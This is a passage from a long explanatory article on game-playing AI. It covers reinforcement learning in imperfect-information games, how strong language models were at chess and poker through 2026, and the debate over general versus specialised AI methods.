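Ataraxos learns with a policy-gradient method, from the same family as the reinforcement learning that improved AlphaGo's policy network in 2016. For years, most researchers thought the circling problem made such methods unsuited to hidden information, so they built neural versions of CFR or fictitious play instead. In tests by Schmid and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning failed to approach an equilibrium.

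Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had set up the plain methods properly. The default settings come from single-player tasks, where a program can safely become predictable. With hidden information, it needs a stronger incentive to keep its play random. They chose five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, with 6 to 27 million decision points each. The games were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They ran seven algorithms on each game with 50 settings apiece, then reran the five best settings, for 7,000 training runs in all.

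Three plain policy-gradient methods performed best, with roughly equal results. The algorithm behind DeepNash and a neural form of fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. A neural form of CFR was not competitive in any of the five games.

Rudolph and colleagues stress that their results do not prove their hypothesis. Four of the five games are very similar, they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, and all runs stopped after 10 million steps. The results also apply only to neural imitations of CFR. Ordinary CFR remains the standard when a game is small enough to store a number for every action at every decision point, as Cepheus did for limit hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues used it to compute the near-perfect strategies in their comparison.

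Neural versions of CFR have also improved since. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, pointed out that most of them imitated the original 2007 algorithm instead of its faster successors. They built networks that imitate newer relatives of CFR+, and report that these approach equilibrium faster than other neural methods that learn only from sampled games. They also object that policy-gradient methods are sensitive to their settings, which is compatible with the findings of Rudolph and colleagues, who needed a large search to find good settings.

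Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that standard policy-gradient methods learn from needlessly noisy results when good play is random. Suppose Ann secretly chooses heads or tails, and Bob wins $1 if he guesses right and loses $1 if he doesn't. If Bob guesses at random, both of Ann's choices are worth zero on average, but she sees a result of +1 or −1 in every game. This noise fades in chess as the players settle on their best moves, but it persists in poker because the best strategy remains random. Fan and Farina therefore trained a second network to estimate the value of every action, and averaged over all the actions a player might have taken next instead of using only the one taken. This cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of the plain methods, for about 5% more computation.

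Fan and Farina's program beat PerfectDou at dou dizhu by 0.15 points a game, the same margin that Sokota and colleagues report for Ataraxos without search. Fan and Farina both worked on Ataraxos too, so this is presumably the same network. In no-limit hold'em, their program won 33 mbb per hand against Slumbot over a million hands, with a standard error of 19, after 63 hours of training on four consumer graphics cards. It didn't search, and nobody chose bet sizes for it in advance. Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win.

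ReBeL's 45 and Supremus's 176 against Slumbot are clearer wins, although they may not have played the same version of it. In hold'em, where a program can keep track of all 1,326 hands, the methods built on CFR and public belief states still have the better record. Stratego has too many possible hidden arrangements to list, so those methods can't run, and the best program combines a policy-gradient method with a search that samples the arrangements.

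## Language models at chess and poker, 2020 to 2026

The programs described so far can play only the games they were trained on, and researchers had to retrain even the most general of them, such as AlphaZero, for each game. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are single trained systems in the sense of the first section. The same finished network will play chess, poker or a game someone has just made up, though not necessarily well. By late 2026 the best of them played chess like strong club players, though nobody built them to play chess, but they would still lose almost every game to Stockfish. Their poker is harder to judge, because in most published tests they have only played each other.

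### Predicting a game instead of searching it

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. A chess game written down as "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6" is also text, and the internet holds millions of such records, so a model can learn which moves usually follow which. This knowledge is enough to get through an opening, but almost every game soon reaches a position that no record contains. From then on the model, which has no board and no built-in rules, has to keep track of the pieces somehow or its moves stop making sense. *LLM chess*, a 2025 column in The Spectator, described this pattern in games between language models. Nearly all began with the Sicilian Defence, the openings often made sense, and the serious errors came later.

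A chess engine applies the rules exactly at every step and compares thousands or millions of future positions. A language model that answers immediately does neither. It is like AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search, which was far weaker than the full program.

Prediction alone can still produce strong chess. In 2024 researchers at DeepMind trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 10 million chess games. Stockfish 16 had scored the legal moves in these games, giving 15 billion data points. The network learned to predict Stockfish's score for a move, so it could play by scoring each legal move once and choosing the best. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (games of a few minutes) on the free chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has about 2730.

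Unlike the language models, this program learned from chess positions rather than ordinary text. It still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched the training positions beforehand and the network learned to predict the results.

General models did much worse at first, with one exception. On a leaderboard called *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, GPT-4 from 2023 is rated 6, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a smaller OpenAI model from the same year, is rated 1643. (The scale has no minimum, and a player who moves at random gets 400.) A plausible reason is that the smaller model continued whatever text it received, as if completing a game record, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to hold conversations. This suggests that a model can have more chess ability than its play in a chat shows.

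### How strong are general models at chess?

The most useful recent figures come from the leaderboard, where models play each other and a few engines whose Lichess ratings are known from thousands of games. Including these engines ties the scale to Lichess's ratings for slower games. These were some of the ratings in mid-November 2026. "High" and "medium" refer to how much reasoning the model writes before it moves.

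| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |

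Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243 to a FIDE rating of roughly 2130, and Claude Fable 5.2's 1867 to about 1650. The models have played so few games that the order of the top three could easily change.

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), by a Princeton team, gives a second set of ratings. Each model played 32 games against eight engines, also anchored to Lichess ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 2201, close to its leaderboard rating. GPT-5.6 Sol got 2071, almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating, although both tests used its high setting.

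Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The eight engines have ratings from 1978 to 2865, so a player rated 2071 should score about 7.5 points out of 32 against them, nearly all against the three weakest. This gives the rating a margin of error of about 180 points either way, and the ranges for the two ratings do not overlap. The Princeton team supplied the first two moves for each side, and on the leaderboard the model also sees a diagram of the board, the earlier moves and its own previous reasoning. Something in the set-up presumably affects Sol's play a great deal and Gemini's very little.

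Another leaderboard, ChessBench, gives ratings of around 1100. The figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a short analysis of the leaderboard. The chatbot Claude wrote the analysis in July 2026, so the figures deserve some caution. Here they are beside the Lichess-based ratings for the same models, at the highest setting each model played there.

| Model | ChessBench | Lichess-based leaderboard |
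|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 501 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 |

The gap between the two scales varies from row to row. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 30 points above GPT-5.5 on ChessBench but almost 1,700 points above it on the other list. At least one of the two scales reflects something besides chess, and the rules about illegal moves are a likely cause.

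On the Lichess-based leaderboard, a model that tries an illegal move gets one more attempt and forfeits if that is illegal too. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempts are legal 98.2% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes a 40-move game with no illegal first attempts slightly less than half the time. If an illegal move lost the game at once, it could not score above 50% against even the weakest opponent, and its rating would stay at about the level of its opponents. With a second attempt, it would forfeit only about one game in 75.

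By late 2026, losing track of the board no longer explains the gap between the best language models and grandmasters, though it was a serious weakness in earlier models and still causes some models to lose games. Claude's analysis of ChessBench concludes instead that language models play weakly because they cannot keep an adequate picture of the board. Its main evidence is that giving a Claude Opus model a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But on the other leaderboard, most of the Claude Opus models of 2026 made legal moves more than 93% of the time without such a list, so the 8% figure looks more like a problem with the format of the test.

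Older results are consistent with fast improvement from a low start. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Models that answered at once won 0.7% of their games on average, and 72% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, won 45%. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium setting. At its low setting, o3 played an adjustable engine and got a rating of 758 on a scale based on chess.com, slightly above that site's average player. The results also changed a lot with the wording and format of the prompt.

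None of the 13 models tested in *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, July 2026) beat Maia-1100, an engine trained to imitate amateur players. The paper was out of date by November, when 23 entries on the Lichess-based leaderboard had higher ratings than Maia-1100.

Single positions are easier to compare than whole games, which a bad prompt or one illegal move can spoil. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. A program generated them from new games, so models cannot have seen them in training. When the test was published in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, got 75%. The weakest, who had an online rating of 2000, got 40%, roughly level with the best model. Those 20 puzzles were harder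 than the full set, since models score about 5 percentage points lower on them, and the players spent only two to seven minutes on each.

### From searching to thinking longer

Language models improved quickly at chess partly by using more computing power on each decision, not only on training. Game programs had already tested this idea. Libratus, for example, led the previous champion program because it solved the rest of each hand during play.

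Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Sandholm, said in a 2024 TED talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to look for a version of this approach that would work outside games, and he contributed to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in September 2024.

Reasoning models use the same principle but mostly different algorithms. CFR and MCTS keep a tree of exact positions and attach numbers to each branch. A reasoning model like o1 writes one long text, in which it can try an idea, find a problem and go back. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which made chains of reasoning that led to good answers more likely. No separate program checks the positions the model considers, and it considers few of them. Bhaskar and colleagues counted an average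 of 24 plies in GPT-5.6 Sol's entire analysis of a position, while Stockfish can examine hundreds of millions of positions in a second.

Even so, most models play much better when they reason for longer. When Kolasani and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's best move rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. The Lichess-based leaderboard lists several models at more than one reasoning setting.

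| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 1758 | 2025 | 2124 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | – | 1174 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 |

Some of these figures rest on five or six games, but the gains for the first three models are too large to be luck. GPT-5.5 gained about 400 points from some reasoning and nothing further from more. An engine gains more predictably from extra time, since each second adds positions that are certain to be legal. Longer reasoning by a language model can also add mistakes, and a model that loses track of where a bishop is will go on analysing the wrong position.

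In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, contrasts Stockfish's calculation with language models, which rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" much as people do. That describes a model that answers at once, but it is at best a partial account of Gemini 4 Argon, which gains more than 350 points when the same network works longer on a position.

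### Queen: a chess network that can explain itself

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted a program that plays like an engine and can also explain its moves. Their program, Queen, joins two already trained networks: a Leela Chess Zero network with 240 million parameters, and SmolLM3, a small general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no special training in chess. Sixteen new layers connect them and let the language model, as it writes, read what each layer of the Leela network has computed about the 64 squares.

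The team first froze both networks and trained only the connection, using questions that a program could check automatically. Early questions asked which pieces stood on a given line of the board. Later ones asked which pieces could attack a given square after a series of up to eight moves, and the model got 96% of these right. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, at a cost of about $650, and the language model learned the format from the roughly 8,600 that recommended a legal and reasonable move. Its rating was then 1782.

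The rest of the training follows the logic of AlphaZero, whose network learned from its own search, but Queen does it with sentences:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It plays each of the three moves and explains the three positions that result.
3. Another language model combines those three explanations into a new explanation of the original position, including why the other two moves are worse.
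4. If the new explanation leads to better play than the old one, it becomes a training example.

The team repeated this seven times, with roughly 150,000 to 285,000 examples each time, and the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. With 32 games per rating, the margin of error is about 160 points, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 may be noise, but the overall gain of 915 points is not. Queen's final rating is close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in Lichess blitz and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison did not include the newer models in the first table above.

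Unlike AlphaZero, which taught itself, Queen relied on Stockfish for its training. Stockfish judged the moves at every step, supplied a good move when all three of the model's own were mistakes, and corrected the numerical evaluations. The team also tried replacing Sol's explanations with ones that a program assembled from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation terms, which Stockfish's developers deleted in 2024. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds of training, compared with 2346 for the original at the same point.

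Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the Leela network alone has a rating of 2987, and argues that the team built a language model that puts a chess engine's judgement into words. The 514 in the title is misleading. The team removed the Leela network from an early version rated 1782 and gave the language model the position as text, and it lost all 32 games. Two other programs in the team's paper that lost all 32 games also have a rating of exactly 514, so 514 is what the calculation returns for a score of zero. The weakest opponent had a rating of 1978, so a player rated 1500 could easily lose every game too.

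The puzzle results are better evidence. The early version avoided a mistake on the first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles with the Leela network, and in 9.7% without it. So Novaknown is right about the main point, and nearly all of Queen's strength depends on a component that learned chess elsewhere. But Queen does not just copy Leela. In 1,000 positions with at least five reasonable moves, the two chose the same move only 46% of the time. Queen is also about 290 points weaker than Leela, an expected score of about 16% against it, so some of Leela's chess ability is lost when it is turned into words.

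Queen's explanations are still its weak point. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 for correct use of chess concepts, and gave Queen 2.8, Gemini 3.3 and itself 3.6. Sol may well favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept the criticism. Their training improves the moves that an explanation discusses, but a wrong description of those moves can pass from one round of training to the next. Queen plays only chess, but they suggest using the same method in other games, robotics and computer use, wherever an expert network exists.

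Meta's Cicero had combined a language model with a planning program four years earlier, with the planning program in charge. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private messages and then all move at once. The kind of self-play that worked in poker is not enough in Diplomacy, because a program has to cooperate with people, who do not play like copies of it. Cicero's planning program predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and looked for a plan that did well against those predictions without departing too far from how people play. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, then wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed the ones that made no sense or revealed too much. In 40 games of an online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice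 the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, which makes it a strong player but not a superhuman one.

### Poker without a yardstick

A chess rating list that includes a few well-known engines gives some indication of a language model's strength on a human scale. The main poker tests lack such a reference point.

*PokerBench*, published by Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues in 2025, was the first large test of language models at poker. It used solvers, programs that compute approximate equilibria, to determine the correct action in 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em. GPT-4 did best of the general models, with 53.55% correct. A model that folded every time would have got 25%. Smaller models improved markedly after training on similar examples. Models with higher scores also won more when they played each other.

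A score like this is a poor measure of exploitability, because the test includes only situations in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time. Suppose the solver bets a certain hand 60% of the time and checks it otherwise. A model that always bets that hand would get full marks for it, but an opponent who noticed would know the model didn't have that hand whenever it checked.

Later tests had models play full hands against each other. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) put 17 models through 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at a ten-player table. Each game lasted 100 hands, and each player started with 100 big blinds. To reduce the effect of luck, the company replayed the same shuffles with the models in different seats. Even so, when several models received a pair of aces in the same situation, their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a win of 467. GPT-5.2 came first,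 but Vals AI concluded that no model dominated and noted that very different styles did well. New entrants played at least 50 games, or 5,000 hands. In a two-player match like Libratus's, chance alone could shift the result by about 200 mbb per hand over 5,000 hands, which is more than Libratus's margin of victory.

*Poker Arena*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most money and finished first in 14 sessions. If all seven models sat in every session and were equally good, the chance that at least one of them would finish first that often is about 6%, so the lead is only suggestive. The test also scored each model on nine skills, such as choosing bet sizes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came fifth on those scores. Either the scores miss something that helps win money or the winnings were partly luck, and 50 sessions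 are too few to tell which.

In February 2026 Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle added two-player no-limit hold'em to Game Arena, where language models compete at games. Libratus and DeepStack had played this form of poker, so it was the best chance to compare them directly with language models. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a tournament, but again against each other.

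No language model played an equilibrium program in these tests, so the results rank the models but don't show how far the best one is from Libratus, or whether it would beat a casual player. A test against Slumbot, which ReBeL and Student of Games both beat, would not be hard to set up. DeepSeek V3.2 cost Vals AI about 1.4 cents a hand, so 100,000 hands would cost around $1,350, or a few times that in a two-player game, where each player makes more decisions. Chance would shift the average over that many hands by only about 45 mbb a hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb a hand, so even a much shorter match would show roughly where a language model falls between matching Slumbot and always folding.

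### Letting the model write the player

A general model that can run programs could play superhuman chess immediately by calling Stockfish, though this would not show how well the model itself understands chess. A more interesting case is a game for which the model has to write the specialised program.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft: Brood War, an older game in the same series as the one AlphaStar learned. The models started from a bot that could only gather resources. They had the source code of three simple demonstration bots and two standard libraries, but no internet access. During the hour they could compile their code, play practice games against human-written bots, read the logs and try again. Each model did this five times, and each resulting bot played 234 games against the same 13 opponents.

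GPT-6 Astra did best, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were practically tied behind them, with win rates of 37% to 39%. Against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, even GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games. The test was easier than a tournament, since it used only three two-player maps and one match-up. But the models had only an hour, and their results might be quite different with a week.

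How a model spent its hour predicted its score better than anything else. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began practising against the strongest opponents early, while their own bots were still losing. Several of the weaker models rarely or never practised against those opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37% after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Across the nine models, scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with a widely used index of overall AI capability, but they did track scores on olympiad programming problems.

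This route combines generality and specialization, which the game programs had kept separate. A general language model writes a bot that can play only StarCraft, with rules as specific as any in Deep Blue.

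## The debate from 2016 to 2026: many lineages or one general method

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began in March 2016, Miles Brundage published an attempt to work out how much of the program's strength came from new ideas and how much from hardware. The smallest AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip and was rated about 2,200. The largest ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips and was rated well above 3,000. So hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional level, adding roughly 100 points for each doubling of the graphics chips.

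Brundage thought the one-chip version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs. That is a bit harsh, since a lead of about 270 points over Crazy Stone means an expected score of 83%. But he was right that the headline comparison mixed up two things. He proposed tracking several states of the art in AI, such as the best result a small team can get from a few machines and the best result 15 to 20 leading researchers can get from a huge cluster. He wanted similar adjustments for training data and effort.

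He also extended the hardware trend from two seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of five minutes, and got a rating of around 3,500, about Lee's level. The forecast was good, but the method would not have predicted AlphaGo Master, which less than a year later was far stronger on a tenth of the computation.

Brundage's last point was that AI had so far produced "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that systems which are themselves general had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. Much of the debate since then has been about whether progress on general approaches leads to general systems.

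### The argument for many kinds of intelligence

The simplest argument for the ecosystem view is that each game program plays only its own game. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* notes that Deep Blue can't play Go, and AlphaGo can't play chess even at a basic level. This was true of those programs, but it no longer holds for AI in general, because one language model now plays passable chess and can at least take part in a poker game.

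The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a broader case in an essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. He compared the idea of a scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. He preferred to picture evolution as a disk growing outwards, with humans on the rim next to cockroaches and bacteria, because every species alive today has been evolving for equally long. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly saw calculators and search engines similarly, as minds that exceed ours in one direction. He expected future AI to branch into new varieties, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". His main premise came from engineering: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions."

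This argument has a gap, because even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions, one system could be ahead of people on all of them, and "smarter than humans" would then mean something. Kelly answered that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, though machines as a class do, but that describes only the machines built so far. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on a Princeton University blog, called his essay unconvincing and said machine intelligence would almost certainly pass ours eventually.

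In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler attributed general intelligence to a collection of AI systems rather than a single one. He pictured all possible tasks as a space, and each AI service, such as translation or image recognition, as a tile that covers part of it. A program represents tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and sends each task to the nearest service. If no tile covers the task, a slower service trains a new one. If that fails too, an AI research system looks for a new design. Drexler argued that a collection that can keep extending itself is general artificial intelligence. No single member needs to be general, because "time, information, and resource constraints are incompatible with universal competence".

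In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet used the game programs to argue that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. People learn chess using abilities that are useful for other things too, so a person's chess skill is evidence of general intelligence. A program can play well without those abilities. Chollet wrote that Deep Blue's designers learned how to build a chess machine, but neither the machine nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

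He thought learning programs could take shortcuts too, because their developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. In his example, a program stores game situations with a good action for each, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the program would play any video game well but be unable to do anything else. He pointed to OpenAI Five, a program that beat champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

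The comparison with a lookup table goes too far for Go. AlphaGo Zero's longest training run covered 29 million games, or some six billion of Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Nearly every position it met in a match was therefore new, so it must have learned something that applies well beyond the positions it had seen. But Chollet was right to expect brittleness, as the attacks on KataGo showed three years later. His claim that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games went out of date within weeks, when MuZero applied a version of the same method to Atari games.

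*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Judah Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, is the fullest recent statement of the case for specialisation. The colleagues include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta. They argue that even human intelligence is specialised, and that we don't notice because we can't see what we are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards. They also argue that an AI that tried both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would lose to specialists at each task, unless it contained specialised parts of its own. They point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein shapes with a design and a training procedure made for that problem.

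Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. Problems differ in structure. In some, everything is visible, and in others, important facts are hidden. Some come with a perfect simulator and others don't.
2. Memory, time and training are limited. A system that concentrates them on one kind of problem will do better at it than a system that spreads them over many.
3. Therefore the best systems for different problems will remain different systems.
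4. Therefore no single scale can tell us how far AI has come.

Kelly defends all four steps. Neither Chollet nor Goldfeder's group accepts the last one, although people often cite them in support of it. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it got. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Both are single scales, but neither measures playing strength, and AlphaZero, which needed 44 million games to learn chess, would not do very well on either.

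### The argument for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that when researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, it helps for a while and is satisfying, but progress then stalls and a simpler method that can use much faster computers wins. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

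His argument, with the step that people usually add to it, runs as follows:

1. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, and will continue to.
2. Search and learning can turn extra computation into better results on almost any problem, while built-in human knowledge stops helping at some point.
3. Therefore general methods will overtake special ones in one field after another.
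4. Therefore fields will advance together, and one scale is a fair summary.

Sutton defends the first three steps and does not discuss the fourth.

Chess fits Sutton's account less well than he suggests. He describes Deep Blue as a victory of massive search over researchers who relied on human understanding. But most chess programmers had switched to searching every move long before then, and Deep Blue relied heavily on added chess knowledge. Sutton's account fits the longer history better, since Stockfish's developers deleted the last of their hand-written evaluation in 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's victory.

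Language models made the argument much more popular. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, wrote that they had proved Sutton's lesson truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, at least for problems suited to search and learning, and asked where its limits lie. In the strongest form of the scaling argument, a larger model trained on more text will acquire new abilities that nobody designed. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown defended something like this in a debate with LeCun. He claimed that a simple rule for predicting the next piece of text leads, at a large enough scale, to complexity that people perceive as understanding.

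Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, believes in general intelligence but not in this recipe. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He gave chess as an example, saying people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of moves. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but its architecture can still be general, in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

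Goldfeder and colleagues replied that this kind of generality means little in practice, because with limited time and memory we can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Kelly had made nearly the same objection in 2017. They have a point, since Deep Blue's IBM supercomputer was also general in the sense that it could compute anything in principle. Hassabis needs to make a claim about how much training a new task takes, which is the quantity his opponents propose to measure.

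The two sides are also closer than the exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and he and LeCun both said that language models alone would not lead there. A few months later, in remarks collected in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis thought such intelligence possible within five years. LeCun said that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without training for them. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called current models generally intelligent, but that they still couldn't learn from experience. So the two sides disagree mostly about what current systems lack, and only partly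 about whether generality exists.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues support the premise about limited resources with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For two search methods *a* and *b* that never try the same option twice, it says that

Σ P(results | problem, *a*) = Σ P(results | problem, *b*)

where each sum runs over every possible problem. In other words, if a method does better than another on some problems, it does worse on others, and overall they come out equal.

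Suppose there are three boxes in a row, each either empty or holding a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. You may open two boxes. Whichever two you choose, and in whatever order, you find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, so no strategy beats any other. Now suppose that a box with a prize never has an empty box to its right, which leaves only four arrangements. You find a prize immediately in three of them if you open the rightmost box first, but in only one if you start with the leftmost.

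The theorem covers all eight arrangements, but the problems people care about are more like the four. Chess positions that look alike usually have similar values, which is why a network can learn to judge them. Nearly all possible problems are instead like a version of chess in which each position's value is random. Chollet makes the point more generally, arguing that the theorem weights all problems equally, although they are not equally common in our universe. Hassabis also accepts the theorem, as a reason why finite systems must specialise around what they are learning. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one method being the best at chess, Go and poker, or one system being better than people at everything people do.

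Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among its tasks, each task's share shrinks to nothing as the number of tasks approaches infinity. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and the argument assumes that practising one doesn't help with another. In games it often helps. AlphaGo Zero became stronger when one network did two jobs, and KataGo learned faster with an extra prediction task. Translation, Drexler's favourite example of a narrow service, improves with wide knowledge of history, psychology and engineering.

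Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at them. Goldfeder's group cites research on this "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for the same network, and the games offer some support. DeepMind's 2024 chess network, which plays without search, is rated about 650 points above the best general language model of late 2026. The two ratings come from different pools and the networks learned from very different data, but the gap is large.

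How much a specialist gains therefore depends on how much structure the tasks share, which has to be measured case by case. Goldfeder and colleagues make their claim hard to test by counting general systems with specialised parts as examples of specialisation. Some large language models do send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, but if that makes a system specialised, hardly any successful general system could count as evidence against the claim.

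### Different techniques, or different dates?

Deep Blue and AlphaGo used different techniques largely because they came nineteen years apart. In December 2017, AlphaZero learned both chess and Go with one algorithm, but the Deep Blue team could not have used it in 1997 because computers were too slow. Generating AlphaZero's chess training games would have taken about five years on a single one of the chips used, which performed up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 managed about one trillion, so it would have needed several centuries.

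Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search in 2026 because the method works well with a small, fast network and because deep calculation is valuable in chess. Its developers know how AlphaZero works, but alpha-beta still plays better chess, so the order in which the methods appeared doesn't explain the choice. These reasons are lasting, and Goldfeder and colleagues can fairly claim Stockfish as their best example. They accept Sutton's lesson about human knowledge but distinguish it from specialisation. Researchers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts how they fold, but the program still benefits from working only on proteins. Stockfish likewise has a learned evaluation but plays only chess.

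Alpha-beta has stayed ahead of MCTS in chess for nine years, though Sutton expects the general method to take only slightly longer than a typical research project to win. Defenders of the single-line view can still say that general search will win eventually, but without a deadline that prediction is hard to prove wrong.

Poker differs from chess in a deeper way, because players cannot see each other's cards. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote in a commentary on AlphaZero, reported by Scientific American, that board games were a logical place for AI to start because players can see all the information they need. Ordinary search fails when cards are hidden, and faster hardware would not have fixed that, so here the difference in technique did reflect a different kind of problem.

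Although chess methods fail at poker, methods built for poker also work for chess, where the public belief state has no uncertainty. Student of Games plays chess, Go and poker, though it is weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. One mathematical theory therefore covers all three games, but in practice a specialist program is still better at each.

### Does the Bitter Lesson fit poker?

Sutton does not mention poker, but part of its history fits his argument well. CFR contains no knowledge of poker, and it improves with every round of computation. The remaining human shortcuts, such as choosing a few bet sizes, caused the worst weaknesses in the programs of the 2010s, and researchers have been removing them since.

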